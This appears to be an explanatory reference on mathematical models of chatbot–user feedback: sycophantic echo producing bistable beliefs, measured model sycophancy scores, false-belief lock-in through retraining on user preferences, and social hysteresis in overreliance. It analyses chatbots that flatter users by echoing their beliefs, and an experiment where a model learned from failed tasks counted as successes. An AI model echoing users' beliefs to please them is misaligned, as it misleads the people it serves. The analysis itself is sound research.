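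### Does this model have two stable regimes?

A user who is already almost certain of the falsehood, and who assumes that the bot is honest, states the falsehood in nearly every round. The bot confirms it with probability π. Otherwise she hears a truthful report, which favours the truth 60 per cent of the time. The chance that her next step is toward the truth is therefore 0.6(1 − π), which exceeds one half only if π is below 1/6.

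Below 1/6, then, every user eventually returns to the truth, although some reach 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood on the way. The extra spirals at π = 0.1 are temporary errors of this kind, and they are not evidence of a second stable regime. Above 1/6, a user who is close to certainty on either side tends to move closer to it. At π = 0.5 the dividing line lies at 40 per cent confidence in the truth. For the bot that reports only real evidence, the corresponding threshold is 5/12, or about 0.42. (These thresholds, too, are this reference's own calculations.)

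Above the threshold, which way the user goes depends on her history, as in a bistable system. But her confidence never levels off, because log-odds have no maximum and old reports never lose their weight. At π = 0.5, a user who is nearly certain of the falsehood moves about 40 net steps further toward it over 100 rounds, and it would take 40 net steps of contrary evidence to reverse that. The model therefore produces runaway confidence in either direction and does not have two stable regimes at finite levels of belief.

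### Adding a pull back to doubt

Unlike this simulation, the statistical model in *The Dynamics of Delusion* lets the influence of earlier messages decay. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) includes a force that returns the user to doubt. It measures her belief as the log-odds H = ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ is the probability she gives to a delusional view and p₂ the probability she gives to the accurate one. She is undecided when H = 0 and leans toward the delusion when H is positive.

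Without a chatbot, probability moves toward the delusional view at rate r₁ and back toward the accurate view at rate r₂:

dp₁/dt = r₁p₂ − r₂p₁

To turn this into an equation for H, divide by p₁p₂, which gives r₁/p₁ − r₂/p₂. Since 1/p₁ = 1 + e⁻ᴴ and 1/p₂ = 1 + eᴴ, the result is:

dH/dt = r₁ − r₂ + r₁e⁻ᴴ − r₂eᴴ

In the symmetric case both rates equal r, and the right-hand side reduces to −2r sinh H. The function sinh H, which is half of eᴴ − e⁻ᴴ, is close to H when H is small and grows much faster than H when it is large. This term always pulls her back toward doubt, and the pull is strongest when she is most certain. The chatbot adds a push in the direction she already leans:

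dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

Here *a* is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes her belief and how strongly she responds to flattery. If either is zero, the push disappears.

When H is small, the equation is approximately dH/dt = (a − 2r)H. If *a* is below 2r, a slight leaning fades and doubt is the only stable state. If *a* is above 2r, a slight leaning in either direction grows. The pull back to doubt increases faster than the push away from it, so the leaning stops growing when the two balance. As *a* rises past 2r, doubt therefore becomes unstable and two stable states replace it, one on each side of zero. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation, after the shape of its graph.

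The condition is equivalent to a loop gain above 1. If the chatbot kept echoing a small belief H₀ without adjusting to the user's replies, her belief would settle at (a/2r)H₀, so the gain of one trip around the loop is a/2r.

With r = 0.5 and a = 1.5, the push and the pull balance when 1.5H = sinh H, which holds at H = 0 and at about +1.62 and −1.62. At +1.62 the user gives the delusional view a probability of about 83 per cent, and at −1.62 she gives the accurate view the same probability. With the same chatbot and parameters, a user who starts at 52 per cent for either view ends up at about 83 per cent for it.

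This is well short of delusional certainty. For a stable belief of 99 per cent, *a* would have to be almost 11 times 2r. Ghosh and colleagues chose all of these values for illustration and did not estimate any parameter from people. Time in the model has no fixed unit, so the equation can't show whether such a change would take an hour or a year.

### What if the chatbot can agree only so much?

In the equation, doubling the user's log-odds doubles the chatbot's push, however certain she already is, because Ghosh and colleagues treat the chatbot's neural network as a linear function to keep the mathematics manageable. Real replies are unlikely to keep becoming more agreeable without limit.

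As a check, which is this reference's own and does not come from the paper, replace aH with a tanh H. The function tanh H is close to H when H is small, but never exceeds 1, so the push can never exceed *a*. Because the slope at zero is unchanged, the threshold is still a = 2r. Above it, the push and the pull balance when a tanh H = 2r sinh H. Dividing both sides by sinh H gives:

cosh H = a/(2r)

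With the same values as before, cosh H = 1.5, so H is about 0.96 and the probability is about 0.72. The table shows how fast the belief changes under each version.

| Belief H | Probability | Change with unlimited echo | Change with limited echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | +0.23 | +0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | +0.32 | −0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | +0.12 | −0.77 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | −0.63 | −2.18 |

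The two stable states therefore exist even when echo is limited, but the limit affects how strong the resulting belief is. With limited echo, a stable belief of 99 per cent requires *a* to be about 50 times 2r.

The result also depends on how strongly the chatbot echoes weak beliefs. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites earlier work in which sycophancy increased as users moved from asking a question to making a statement and then to expressing conviction. Suppose that a chatbot hardly echoes a mild opinion but strongly echoes a firm one. A simple way to model this is to set the push equal to a tanh³ H. With r = 0.5 and a = 3, doubt remains stable, but so do beliefs of about 83 per cent on either side. The chatbot's push carries a user further only if her belief passes 69 per cent, and below that she returns to doubt. In this variant, which is also this reference's own, only a user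 who arrives with a fairly strong belief is at risk.

### How much do real chatbots echo?

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) made the closest measurement in *Pander Score*. They wrote prompts about 349 factual claims in which the user sounded anything from sceptical to convinced, and tried not to add any new evidence. Other language models judged how much belief each prompt and each reply expressed. The score is the slope of the reply's log-odds against the user's, multiplied by 100. As of August 2026, eight leading models scored between 1 and 28 in ordinary conversation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the lowest score, which is not significantly different from zero, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had the highest. When the user assigned a task instead of asking a question, the scores rose to between 17 and 70.

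If we take this slope as the strength of echo in the equation, GLM-5.2's value in conversation is 0.28, and the user's response to flattery would have to be more than 3.6 times 2r for *a* to exceed 2r. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slope of 0.07, it would have to be more than about 14 times 2r. Nobody has measured this response, so we can't tell from these slopes whether real users are above the threshold.

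A chatbot with a positive slope can still disagree with the user. The regression by Botas and colleagues includes a separate starting level for each claim, which reflects the model's own view of it. Suppose a chatbot gives a claim 5 per cent when the user sounds neutral. With a slope of 0.28, its reply to a user who is 95 per cent certain would express about 11 per cent. That reply moves towards her view but still contradicts it, and would probably reduce her confidence. With GLM-5.2's slope of 0.70 from the task-based test, the reply would express 29 per cent. The equation has no term for the chatbot's own view, so it applies best to questions on which the chatbot has no firm position. Botas and colleagues tested only single replies, and a chatbot might concede more over a long conversation.

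### When one view has an advantage

The rates r₁ and r₂ need not be equal, because some people are more inclined than others to accept a particular claim. Without a chatbot, the user in the model would settle at a probability of r₁/(r₁ + r₂) for the delusional view. When the rates differ, one stable state already exists and the other appears some distance away, rather than both appearing together at a single point. An unstable point appears at the same time, between the two stable states. This is called a saddle-node bifurcation.

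Ghosh and colleagues show that two stable states can exist only if *a* exceeds 2√(r₁r₂). Even then, a large difference between the rates can remove one of the states. Their example uses r₂ = 0.4 and a = 1.5. If r₁ is 0.5, solving their equation puts the stable levels of belief in the delusion at about 18 and 89 per cent, with the dividing line at 41 per cent. A user who starts undecided is above that line, so she moves to the delusional state, whereas without the chatbot she would have settled at 56 per cent.

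If r₁ rises above about 0.55, the more accurate state disappears. Just before that, a user in this state gives the delusion a probability of about 29 per cent, and a small further increase in her inclination toward it takes her to roughly 90 per cent. Someone watching only her stated belief would have seen it rise modestly, from 18 to 29 per cent, before this jump.

### How random evidence moves a user between states

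A chatbot that searches the web also brings in evidence of varying quality. Ghosh and colleagues model this evidence as a steady push on the user's belief plus random variation. The push favours the accurate view when the sources are good. The size of both effects depends on how much weight the user gives to cited sources.

They picture the user's belief as a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for each stable state, and a hill between them at the point of doubt. The steady push tilts the landscape. In the symmetric example with a = 1.5, a push of more than about 0.33 toward the accurate view removes the delusional valley. If the echo is limited, a push of about 0.17 is enough.

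Random variation can carry the ball over the hill even when the landscape is not tilted. A run of misleading articles may do this as easily as a run of good ones, so the user can move in either direction. The average wait grows exponentially with the height of the hill, which is 0.34 in the original symmetric example and 0.11 with limited echo. With a noise strength of 0.05, Kramers' formula, a standard approximation for such escapes, gives an average wait of about 7,900 time units in the first case and 85 in the second. By this comparison, which is also this reference's own, assuming unlimited echo makes the states look far more permanent. The approximation is rough for a hill as low as 0.11, but the difference between the two waits is too large for that to change the conclusion.

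Random evidence also decides the outcome for a user who starts nearly undecided. Ghosh and colleagues simulated 50 conversations from almost the same neutral point, and some ended in each state. They suggest that repeatedly starting conversations from a neutral point could test whether a chatbot is sycophantic.

Selected evidence is harder to escape than random evidence. If a chatbot chooses true sources that fit what the user already believes, the push from the evidence grows with H, as the echo does, and the two add together. Two stable states can then exist even for a user who is immune to flattery, if she trusts the sources enough. Chandra and colleagues' simulation used a different method and found something similar: their suspicious user was most vulnerable to a bot that selected true reports.

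### Users who also listen to other people

Most users also discuss their beliefs with friends and colleagues. In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) place many copies of their user in a simulated social network, where each copy's beliefs move toward those of the people she is connected to. A few well-connected people, called teachers, learn the truth at a steady speed and ignore what others think.

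When ordinary users influence one another, they stay close together, but their average belief does not move, because each pull on one person has an equal and opposite pull on another. Only the chatbots, the evidence, the users' own inclinations and the teachers move the average, *m*. Leaving out random variation, the equation for it is:

dm/dt = h(m) + w(T − m)

Here h(m) contains the single-user terms, T is the teachers' belief in log-odds, and *w* is their total influence, which depends on their share of the network's connections. The teachers reduce the effective strength of the echo from *a* to a − w. The paper defines a "resilience constant", C = (a − w)/(2√(r₁r₂)), and the average belief can have two stable states only if C is above 1. In that case, as T falls, the delusional state disappears at a tipping point and the whole group moves toward the truth.

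The teachers' position in the network matters a great deal. In one example, the user is symmetric with a = 1.5, people have six connections on average, and social influence has the paper's default strength of 0.1. If the teachers are the best-connected 5 per cent of a network with a few very popular members, they hold about 22 per cent of all connections. The paper's formula then puts the tipping point at T = −1.53, where the teachers still give the delusion a probability of 18 per cent. The same number of teachers in average positions would have to reach T = −9.9, or odds of about 20,000 to 1 against the delusion. This second result also shows a weakness in the model, because a teacher's pull grows with the distance between her belief and her listener's, which makes an extremely certain teacher extremely persuasive. In real life, people might stop listening to a friend with such extreme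 views.

The paper's recommendation for a limited budget depends on the same assumption. Ghosh and colleagues fix the product of the teachers' share of connections and their speed of learning, and ask whether a few fast teachers or many slow ones would free the group sooner. By their formula, a few fast teachers would do so if the teachers start out more deluded than the group's average belief at the tipping point, and many slow teachers would if they start out less deluded. The paper's conclusion recommends a few fast teachers without repeating this condition, although the obvious choice would be people who already know the truth, and who therefore start out less deluded.

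The evidence for tipping comes only from simulated networks. In most of them, the tipping times agreed closely with the formula. They differed from it in networks where a person's friends tend to know one another, as they often do in real life, and when social influence was very weak. If the printed settings are correct, the paper's first simulation doesn't show tipping. With a = 1.0, r₁ = 0.8 and r₂ = 0.4, C is at most 0.88 even without teachers, so those users have only one stable belief, which the teachers gradually pull toward the truth.

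## Can a model that learns from its users lock a population into a false belief?

A chatbot that learns from its users can spread one person's opinion to all the others and later learn it again from them. Qiu and colleagues describe this process with equations in which a population is certain to settle on a false belief once users and chatbot trust each other enough. The equations don't predict the size of the error, which can be very small when trust is modest. Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the process in real conversations, with mixed results.

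### How the group counts the same evidence twice

The equations describe a group estimating an unknown number. Suppose 100 people and a chatbot estimate the depth of a lake. In every round, the chatbot and each person take one sounding, which is right on average but typically off by a metre. Each person's private belief is the average of her own soundings so far. Its precision (one divided by the variance) rises by 1 with every sounding, so a precision of 50 means she is as sure as 50 soundings would justify.

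Nobody else sees this private belief. A user tells the chatbot her aggregate belief, which combines her own soundings with whatever the chatbot last told her. The chatbot combines its own soundings with the aggregate beliefs of all the users and sends everyone the result. Users do not talk to each other. Both users and the chatbot give more weight to more precise beliefs when combining them, as Bayes' rule requires when the beliefs come from independent evidence.

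Here the chatbot's estimate and the user's own notes are not independent, because both contain her sounding. When the chatbot gives her its estimate in the next round, she takes it for a separate source and adds it to her notes. She then reports the combined belief, and the chatbot again treats it as new evidence. Qiu and colleagues argue that this resembles real practice, because developers train on people's preferences as if earlier versions of the model had not influenced those preferences, and users tend to see a chatbot as an objective third party.

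The trust matrix, **W**, sets how much weight each member of the group gives to each other member's stated precision. A value of 0 means the member ignores the other, 1 means it takes the other's precision at face value, and a value above 1 means it trusts the other more than itself. The chatbot's trust in each user is λ₁, which represents how strongly it learns from people's preferences. Each user's trust in the chatbot is λ₂. All other entries are 0.

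### Where the threshold comes from

Let N be the size of the group including the chatbot, *p* the precision that comes from one's own soundings, *A* the precision of the chatbot's aggregate belief and *U* that of each user's. Then:

Aₜ₊₁ = pₜ₊₁ + (N − 1)λ₁Uₜ

Uₜ₊₁ = pₜ₊₁ + λ₂Aₜ

The soundings add a steady amount each round. Whether total precision also feeds on itself depends on the largest eigenvalue of the trust matrix. An eigenvalue is a factor η by which the matrix multiplies some pattern of values while leaving their proportions unchanged. For the pattern (A, U), that means:

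ηA = (N − 1)λ₁U and ηU = λ₂A

Multiplying the two equations and cancelling AU gives η² = (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, so the largest eigenvalue is √((N − 1)λ₁λ₂). If it is above 1, precision grows exponentially, and the threshold is therefore:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

This product is the loop gain for the two-round trip from users to chatbot and back. It multiplies the weight of the evidence, not the belief itself. With 100 users and trust of 0.12 on each side, a user's report returns to her at 0.0144 of its original weight. But it also reaches the other 99 users, who pass it on in their own reports, so the total weight that comes back to the group is 1.44 times what went in.

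The table gives results for N = 101. The last two columns, calculated for this report, show how sure each user is after 50 rounds.

| Trust on each side | Loop gain | Largest eigenvalue | User's precision, in soundings | User's stated margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 238 | 6.5 cm |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 713 | 3.7 cm |
| 0.12 | 1.44 | 1.2 | 149,000 | 0.3 cm |

The whole group has taken 5,050 soundings by then. Pooling them all and counting each one once would give a margin of error of 1.4 cm. When trust is 0.09 or 0.10, users claim less precision than that, because they discount the chatbot's reports by more than the double counting inflates them. When trust is 0.12, they claim almost 30 times the precision that the pooled soundings could justify.

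Below the threshold, users' beliefs approach the true depth. At the threshold they still do, but precision grows with the square of time, so users eventually become overconfident, after about 365 rounds in this example. Above the threshold, by the theorem, the chance of ever reaching the true value is zero. Qiu and colleagues also ran 15 simulations at each of three loop gains (0.9, 1.0 and 1.1), and every run at 1.1 settled on a false value.

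An extension lets trust differ between users and change slowly over time. Multiply the two trust values for each user, add up the results, and lock-in follows if the total always stays above 1 by some fixed margin. (The printed proof uses a theorem about matrices in which influence eventually flows from everyone to everyone in the same round. In this matrix it alternates between users and chatbot, so the theorem does not strictly apply, although precision still grows exponentially and the conclusion probably holds.)

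### How wrong is the belief that locks in?

The main theorem is printed with the symbol for a user's private belief, but it must be about the aggregate belief, because the proof in the appendix defines the error on that. The theorem would be wrong for a private belief, which is an average of independent soundings and always approaches the true depth. A locked-in user therefore has good evidence in her own notes but gives it hardly any weight. At a trust of 0.12, her 50 soundings supply about 0.03 per cent of the precision she claims after 50 rounds.

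Early soundings mostly determine the group's final belief, because the loop has had the most time to multiply them. At an eigenvalue of 1.2, each round's soundings have 1/1.2 the weight of the previous round's, and the first ten rounds supply 84 per cent of the final belief. By this reference's calculation, the group's permanent error is then typically about 4 cm. That is as accurate as a simple average of some 650 soundings, so a user who ignored the chatbot would need about 650 rounds to do as well. The belief is false in the theorem's sense, since it never reaches the true depth. Few people would mind an error of 4 cm in a lake's depth, but the stated margin of 3 mm would mislead them.

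More trust makes the error larger. If both trust values were 0.5, the first two rounds would supply 96 per cent of the final belief, and the typical error would be 9 to 20 cm. The error is given as a range because beliefs in odd and even rounds settle at slightly different values. All these errors are small partly because the mistakes in a round's 101 independent soundings mostly cancel out. The loop would preserve almost all of a mistake that everyone shared at the start, such as a rumour or a wrong entry in a popular encyclopedia, because shared mistakes do not cancel out.

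This kind of lock-in differs from bistability. In the single-user equation of *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, a user can settle at one of two levels of belief and returns to that level after a small disturbance. In the lake example, the group can settle on any depth. Once everyone's precision is enormous, nothing pulls the shared estimate back to a particular value, so if something shifted everyone's belief by 10 cm, it would stay shifted by almost exactly 10 cm. There is a tipping point at a loop gain of 1, but no pair of stable regimes beyond it.

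Other equations for retraining do produce separate stable regimes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), a system chooses among *n* possible outputs and retrains only on those that users have picked, while users come to like what they are shown. Each output can become a stable end state, in which the system produces only that output and users' tastes match it exactly. If the system and its users both start sufficiently biased toward one output, the share of all the others shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, which the paper calls "winner lock-in". An output is sure to win from a wider range of starting points when it has a bigger advantage among users whose tastes already match it.

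That result holds for a system trained only on its own selected outputs, and it concerns tastes rather than beliefs about facts. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, study a similar loop in which the model's owner first filters the outputs and the public then chooses which to keep. They prove that no selection process of the type they consider can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both parties equal influence and make the outcome independent of the starting point. The outcome therefore depends on history in several formal accounts of retraining, but the accounts differ on whether there are a few possible outcomes or a continuous range.

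### What could keep the loop gain below 1?

Qiu and colleagues call (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1 "a relatively weak condition" because 100 users meet it with trust above 0.1 on both sides. By the same formula, a chatbot with a million users would meet it with trust of 0.001. But they add in a footnote that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows, and that a poll of 5 million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends.

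The footnote matters because lock-in depends on how the chatbot combines its users' beliefs. The example assumes that the chatbot adds up the precision of all its users, so that 100 people who agree make it 100 times as sure as one. If it takes their average instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out, and the loop gain is λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the chatbot's report more than their own belief, however many users there were. Real training probably lies somewhere between adding and averaging, and Qiu and colleagues did not estimate either trust value from data, so it is unknown whether any actual chatbot is above the threshold.

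The same formula applies to an assistant that learns from only one person, for instance through stored memory. With N = 2 the threshold is λ₁λ₂ = 1, so if trust is equal on both sides, lock-in requires each to trust the other more than itself. By this measure, a shared model locks in much more easily than a personal one, provided it adds up its users' confidence.

Independent evidence can also counteract lock-in. Qiu and colleagues mention human fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion, but leave open how these interact with the loop. The lake example suggests a partial answer. Above the threshold, users there lock in a false value even though they never stop taking soundings, because steady evidence can't keep up with precision that grows exponentially. Better evidence does make the locked-in value more accurate, especially if it arrives early. If the chatbot also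 received 1,000 independent soundings per round from a survey ship, the permanent error at an eigenvalue of 1.2 would fall from about 4 cm to 1 cm, again by this reference's calculation.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) uses different equations and reaches a more hopeful result. Earlier theory could show that repeated retraining settles down when a model's influence on its own data is small. The new paper finds that retraining picks up "stable signals", the factors in an outcome that do not depend on the model, even if they are weak compared with the model's own influence. It also works out when the effect of the starting point disappears for language models trained repeatedly on a mixture of real and generated text. The difference from Qiu and colleagues probably lies in how old evidence accumulates. In the lake example, each pass through the loop multiplies the weight of what the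 group already believes, so a new depth measurement counts for less each time. A system that did not multiply this weight would have a much better chance of learning the lake's true depth.

Training on tasks with checkable answers also weakens the link from users to the system. A program can test whether code runs or a proof is valid, so the training signal does not depend on whether anybody liked the answer. In the equations, this training adds to the chatbot's own evidence and lowers λ₁ for subjects with checkable answers. It has much less effect on questions about politics, morals or a user's private life, where no program can check the answer.

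### Can retraining go wrong when everyone wants the same thing?

Retraining can also settle in the wrong place without false confidence. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that shares its users' aims, so neither side has any reason to flatter or mislead the other. Users adapt strategically to the system, and their prompts show only part of what they want. The developer retrains "greedily", meaning the system does whatever has worked best so far and does not deliberately try alternatives to learn more about them.

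Banihashem and colleagues find that such a system may explore too little and stabilise at an outcome worse than the best available equilibrium (a combination of behaviours that neither side could improve by changing its own part alone). This has some chance of happening in every problem that fits their equations.

A small example, constructed for this report, shows how greedy learning gets stuck. Suppose an assistant can explain a tax form in two ways, one that helps 60 per cent of users and one that helps 50 per cent. It tries each once and from then on uses whichever has the higher success rate so far. There is a 20 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the better explanation fails its only trial and the worse one succeeds. The assistant then never tries the better explanation again, because that explanation's success rate stays at zero, while the worse one's can never fall to zero after a success.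 No user has been deceived, and later records accurately show that the worse explanation often works.

Banihashem and colleagues also find that in some problems the system can end up in a strictly worse state than the one it started in, which they call model deterioration. They note that this is not limited to a few unusual cases, though unlike lack of exploration, it cannot happen in every problem. Their results concern how well the system and its users do together, not what users believe. Also, although failure is possible in every problem, it may be very unlikely in most of them.

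*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), which studies people who learn from each other's results, argues that deliberate exploration is needed even when individuals may try things out for themselves.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) shows how much a few early errors can matter. In its experiment, a small language model practised shopping tasks with simulated users and learned each night from the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one version, the model had to judge success from the user's reaction. The simulated users were fairly realistic, and some thanked the model warmly and left without what they had asked for.

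Two of the five runs reached exam scores of 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. On the first night, each of these three had learned from one to three failed attempts that were counted as successes because they ended in a polite goodbye. In one, the shopper wanted size 6.5 loafers for under $60, and the assistant bought nothing. Failed attempts made up at least 96 per cent of what the three runs learned from. Runs given the true outcome averaged 62, with very little variation, which supports the case for checkable tasks.

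This is the closest experimental parallel to the theory, because the same system under the same conditions ended in two very different states. But the experiment had only five runs, used simulated users, and showed a collapse in the model's skill at shopping rather than in anyone's beliefs.

### A simulation with 100 language-model agents

To see whether beliefs expressed in words would also converge, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people and one authority. The simulated people started with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations and whether people will remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, they told the authority their beliefs, heard the view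 it had formed from the group's beliefs, and then updated their own. A larger model, GPT-4.1, placed every belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme positions.

On all four topics, opinions became less varied and gathered near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, opinions started in two clusters with a mean close to 0.5, and after 200 rounds they were tightly packed around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

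The instructions gave the agents strong reasons to converge. They described the authority as an expert and each agent as having an elevated level of trust in the authority's knowledge. They also limited each answer to fewer than ten words, required an unambiguous stance, and forbade calling the issue complex. In one published exchange, an agent that had blamed Ginsburg's pride for damaging her legacy switched sides as soon as it was told that her decision reflected resilience. People rarely abandon a strong political view after one short reply. A better guide to how much they move is the experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which a single AI response moved opinions by an average of 10.9 points out of 100.

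The end points also do not follow from the formal theory. In the equations, a group's final belief is a weighted average of its early evidence, so a group that starts evenly divided should usually finish near the middle, but the simulated agents finished near an extreme. The ban on "complex" answers may have pushed them there, or GPT-4.1-Nano may lean toward one side of each topic. Since the same model played all the agents and the authority, such a leaning would have moved them all in the same direction. A run in which the agents reconsidered their views 200 times without an authority would help separate the effect of this leaning from that of the feedback loop.

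No new evidence reached the agents during the 200 rounds either. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and want later simulations to include new evidence, because lock-in means that a belief survives contrary evidence. Most of the topics also have no agreed right answer. The simulation therefore shows that language models given these instructions can reach agreement by talking to each other, but it can't show a population settling on a false belief.

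### The test on real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then studied WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT on an independent website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use. They reasoned that if users and the chatbot reinforce each other's ideas, users' messages should become less varied over time, and this should happen faster once a new version of the model, trained on more recent human data, is introduced.

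To measure variety, they used language models to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged these in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad subjects near the trunk. Their main measure, lineage diversity, takes pairs of concepts at random and finds the smallest branch that holds both. Two kinds of tea share a small branch, while tea and tax law may share only the trunk. In symbols:

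D = 1 − log E[|T| / |T(u,v)|] / log |T|

Here |T| is the number of concepts in the tree, |T(u,v)| is the number on the smallest branch shared by the concepts *u* and *v*, and E is the average over all pairs. If the tree held a million concepts and the smallest branch shared by each pair held 1,000, D would be 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. D is 1 when all the concepts are unrelated and 0 when they are identical. Most of the tests use only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion, which the paper calls value-laden.

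Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people talking to GPT-4 and rose among people talking to GPT-3.5-turbo. Both changes were statistically significant. When Qiu and colleagues counted all concepts, diversity fell among users of both models. They suggest that users may have moved specialised work from one model to the other, but accept that this would not explain such a large difference in value-laden subjects.

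Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design to estimate the effect of new versions. This method fits separate curves to the data before and after a switch and tests whether the slope changes abruptly at that date. Most other influences, such as the slow spread of chatbots to new kinds of user, should change smoothly and leave no kink. The main measure turned significantly downward at all three switches in the data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo. The result was robust for the first GPT-3.5-turbo switch. For the second, only one of the other five measures, lineage diversity across all concepts, also fell significantly. Three declined, but not significantly. The fifth, topic entropy, which measures how evenly the concepts spread across fixed topics, rose, just short of significance. Qiu and colleagues therefore call the evidence for this second switch ambiguous.

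A change in the mix of users could also produce a kink, so Qiu and colleagues followed individuals from the most active 1 per cent of users. They tested whether each person's messages became less varied after a version switch, allowing for time, language, conversation length and other factors. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Measure of diversity | Direction after a switch | p-value |
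|---|---|---|
| Lineage, all concepts | Down | 0.495 |
| Lineage, automated use removed | Down | 0.353 |
| Lineage, value-laden (main measure) | Down | 0.070 |
| Depth in the tree, value-laden | Down | 0.983 |
| Topic entropy, value-laden | Down | 0.035 |
| Difference between conversations, value-laden | Down | 0.030 |

The six rows cover overlapping sets of conversations, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. The two significant rows also divide concepts into the same fixed topics, a method Qiu and colleagues consider cruder than their main measure. The main estimate is based on 181 people.

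Even a clear kink would not prove a loop exists, because a new version can differ from the old one in many ways besides what it learned from recent users. For example, if it refused to write political satire, people would stop asking for satire and their messages would become less varied, even though the model had not learned anyone's beliefs. The data include what users typed before and after each switch, but not what OpenAI trained each version on. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and describe the results as early-stage evidence.

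The measure also records what people talk about rather than what they think. Two users who argue for and against abortion mention the same concepts, so the measure counts them as alike. A group that agreed about everything could still score high if its members asked about many different subjects. The instructions for extracting concepts include a sample conversation in which a user asks what "reality shifting" is and whether any government has studied it. The sample answer lists "reality shifting", "government" and "conspiracy theory", but not whether the user believes any of it. Measured diversity could therefore fall while opinions moved apart, or rise while everyone came to share the same false belief.

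Later papers cite Qiu and colleagues, but none appears to have repeated the WildChat test or examined it in detail. Qiu and colleagues would prefer randomised trials, which they think companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run. They suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for only some users.

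## Why might removing the cause fail to undo the shift?

An operator that finds its AI system has changed users' habits or beliefs can restore the old settings or withdraw the system. If only one stable regime exists under the restored conditions, users return to it, though perhaps slowly. If two exist, users may stay in the new one, an effect called hysteresis. Hysteresis appears in mathematical models of reliance and of skill, and researchers have measured it in groups of language models, but nobody has yet demonstrated it in people who use AI systems.

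### An office that stops checking

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, with or without checking it. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, studies people who decide whether to check partly by watching what others do. In the simplest version of the model, the share *u* of people who use AI answers unchecked solves:

u = σ(θ(su − c))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The term *c* is the advantage of checking, for example the value of the errors it catches minus the time it takes. The term *s* is the pull of other people's visible behaviour, and θ is how sharply people respond to small differences between their options. The share *u* appears on both sides of the equation because people who skip checks make skipping look normal to everyone else.

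A small rise in *u* comes back multiplied by θs × u(1 − u), which is the loop gain. Since u(1 − u) is at most 1/4, the gain can exceed 1 only if θs is above 4, and this is Biswas's first condition for two stable regimes. The second is that *c* lies within a certain interval. If checking is clearly worthwhile or clearly pointless, nearly everyone makes the same choice whatever their colleagues do. At the ends of the interval the gain is exactly 1, which gives:

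u = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4/(θs))) and c = su − (1/θ) ln(u/(1 − u))

With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, θs is 6, and the interval runs from 0.2585 to 0.3415. Suppose the people are law office clerks whose deadlines tighten until checking is much less attractive, then relax again. The table, calculated from the equation, covers both the tightening and the relaxing.

| Advantage of checking, *c* | Unchecked use as *c* falls | Unchecked use as *c* rises again |
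|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.35 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.34 | 4% | 82% |
| 0.30 | 7% | 93% |
| 0.26 | 18% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 96% |

As *c* falls from 0.40 to 0.26, the share of clerks who skip checks rises gradually to 18 per cent. A slight further fall removes the careful regime, and the share jumps to 96 per cent. When the deadlines relax and *c* returns to 0.30, 93 per cent of clerks still skip checks, although only 7 per cent did at that value before. Both shares are stable at 0.30, and which one the clerks settle at depends on whether the share starts above or below 50 per cent. The careless regime disappears only when *c* rises above 0.3415, and the share then falls back to about 4 per cent.

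An office that started at 0.30 would therefore stay careless even after its manager restored the original deadlines. The manager could still reverse the change by making checking more attractive than it had ever been, and could later let *c* return to 0.30 without the office losing the habit of checking. Without the pull of colleagues (s = 0), unchecked use would have risen from 2 to 8 per cent, then returned to 2 per cent as soon as the deadlines were restored.

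The AI system never changes in this model. The feedback runs from one user to another, so the equation describes how a group gets stuck in its use of a fixed tool. This is simpler than the loop between users and a system that learns from them.

### The fuller simulation tips without hysteresis

Biswas also simulated 400 users over 100 rounds. They could solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer or check it, and they revised their trust in the AI as they went. When the pull of visible unchecked use rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of decisions in which users checked an AI answer fell from 29 per cent to 0.2 per cent. However, the change was smooth and showed no hysteresis, since populations that began with low trust ended in the same place as those that began with high trust at every value of *s*, even when θ was 30.

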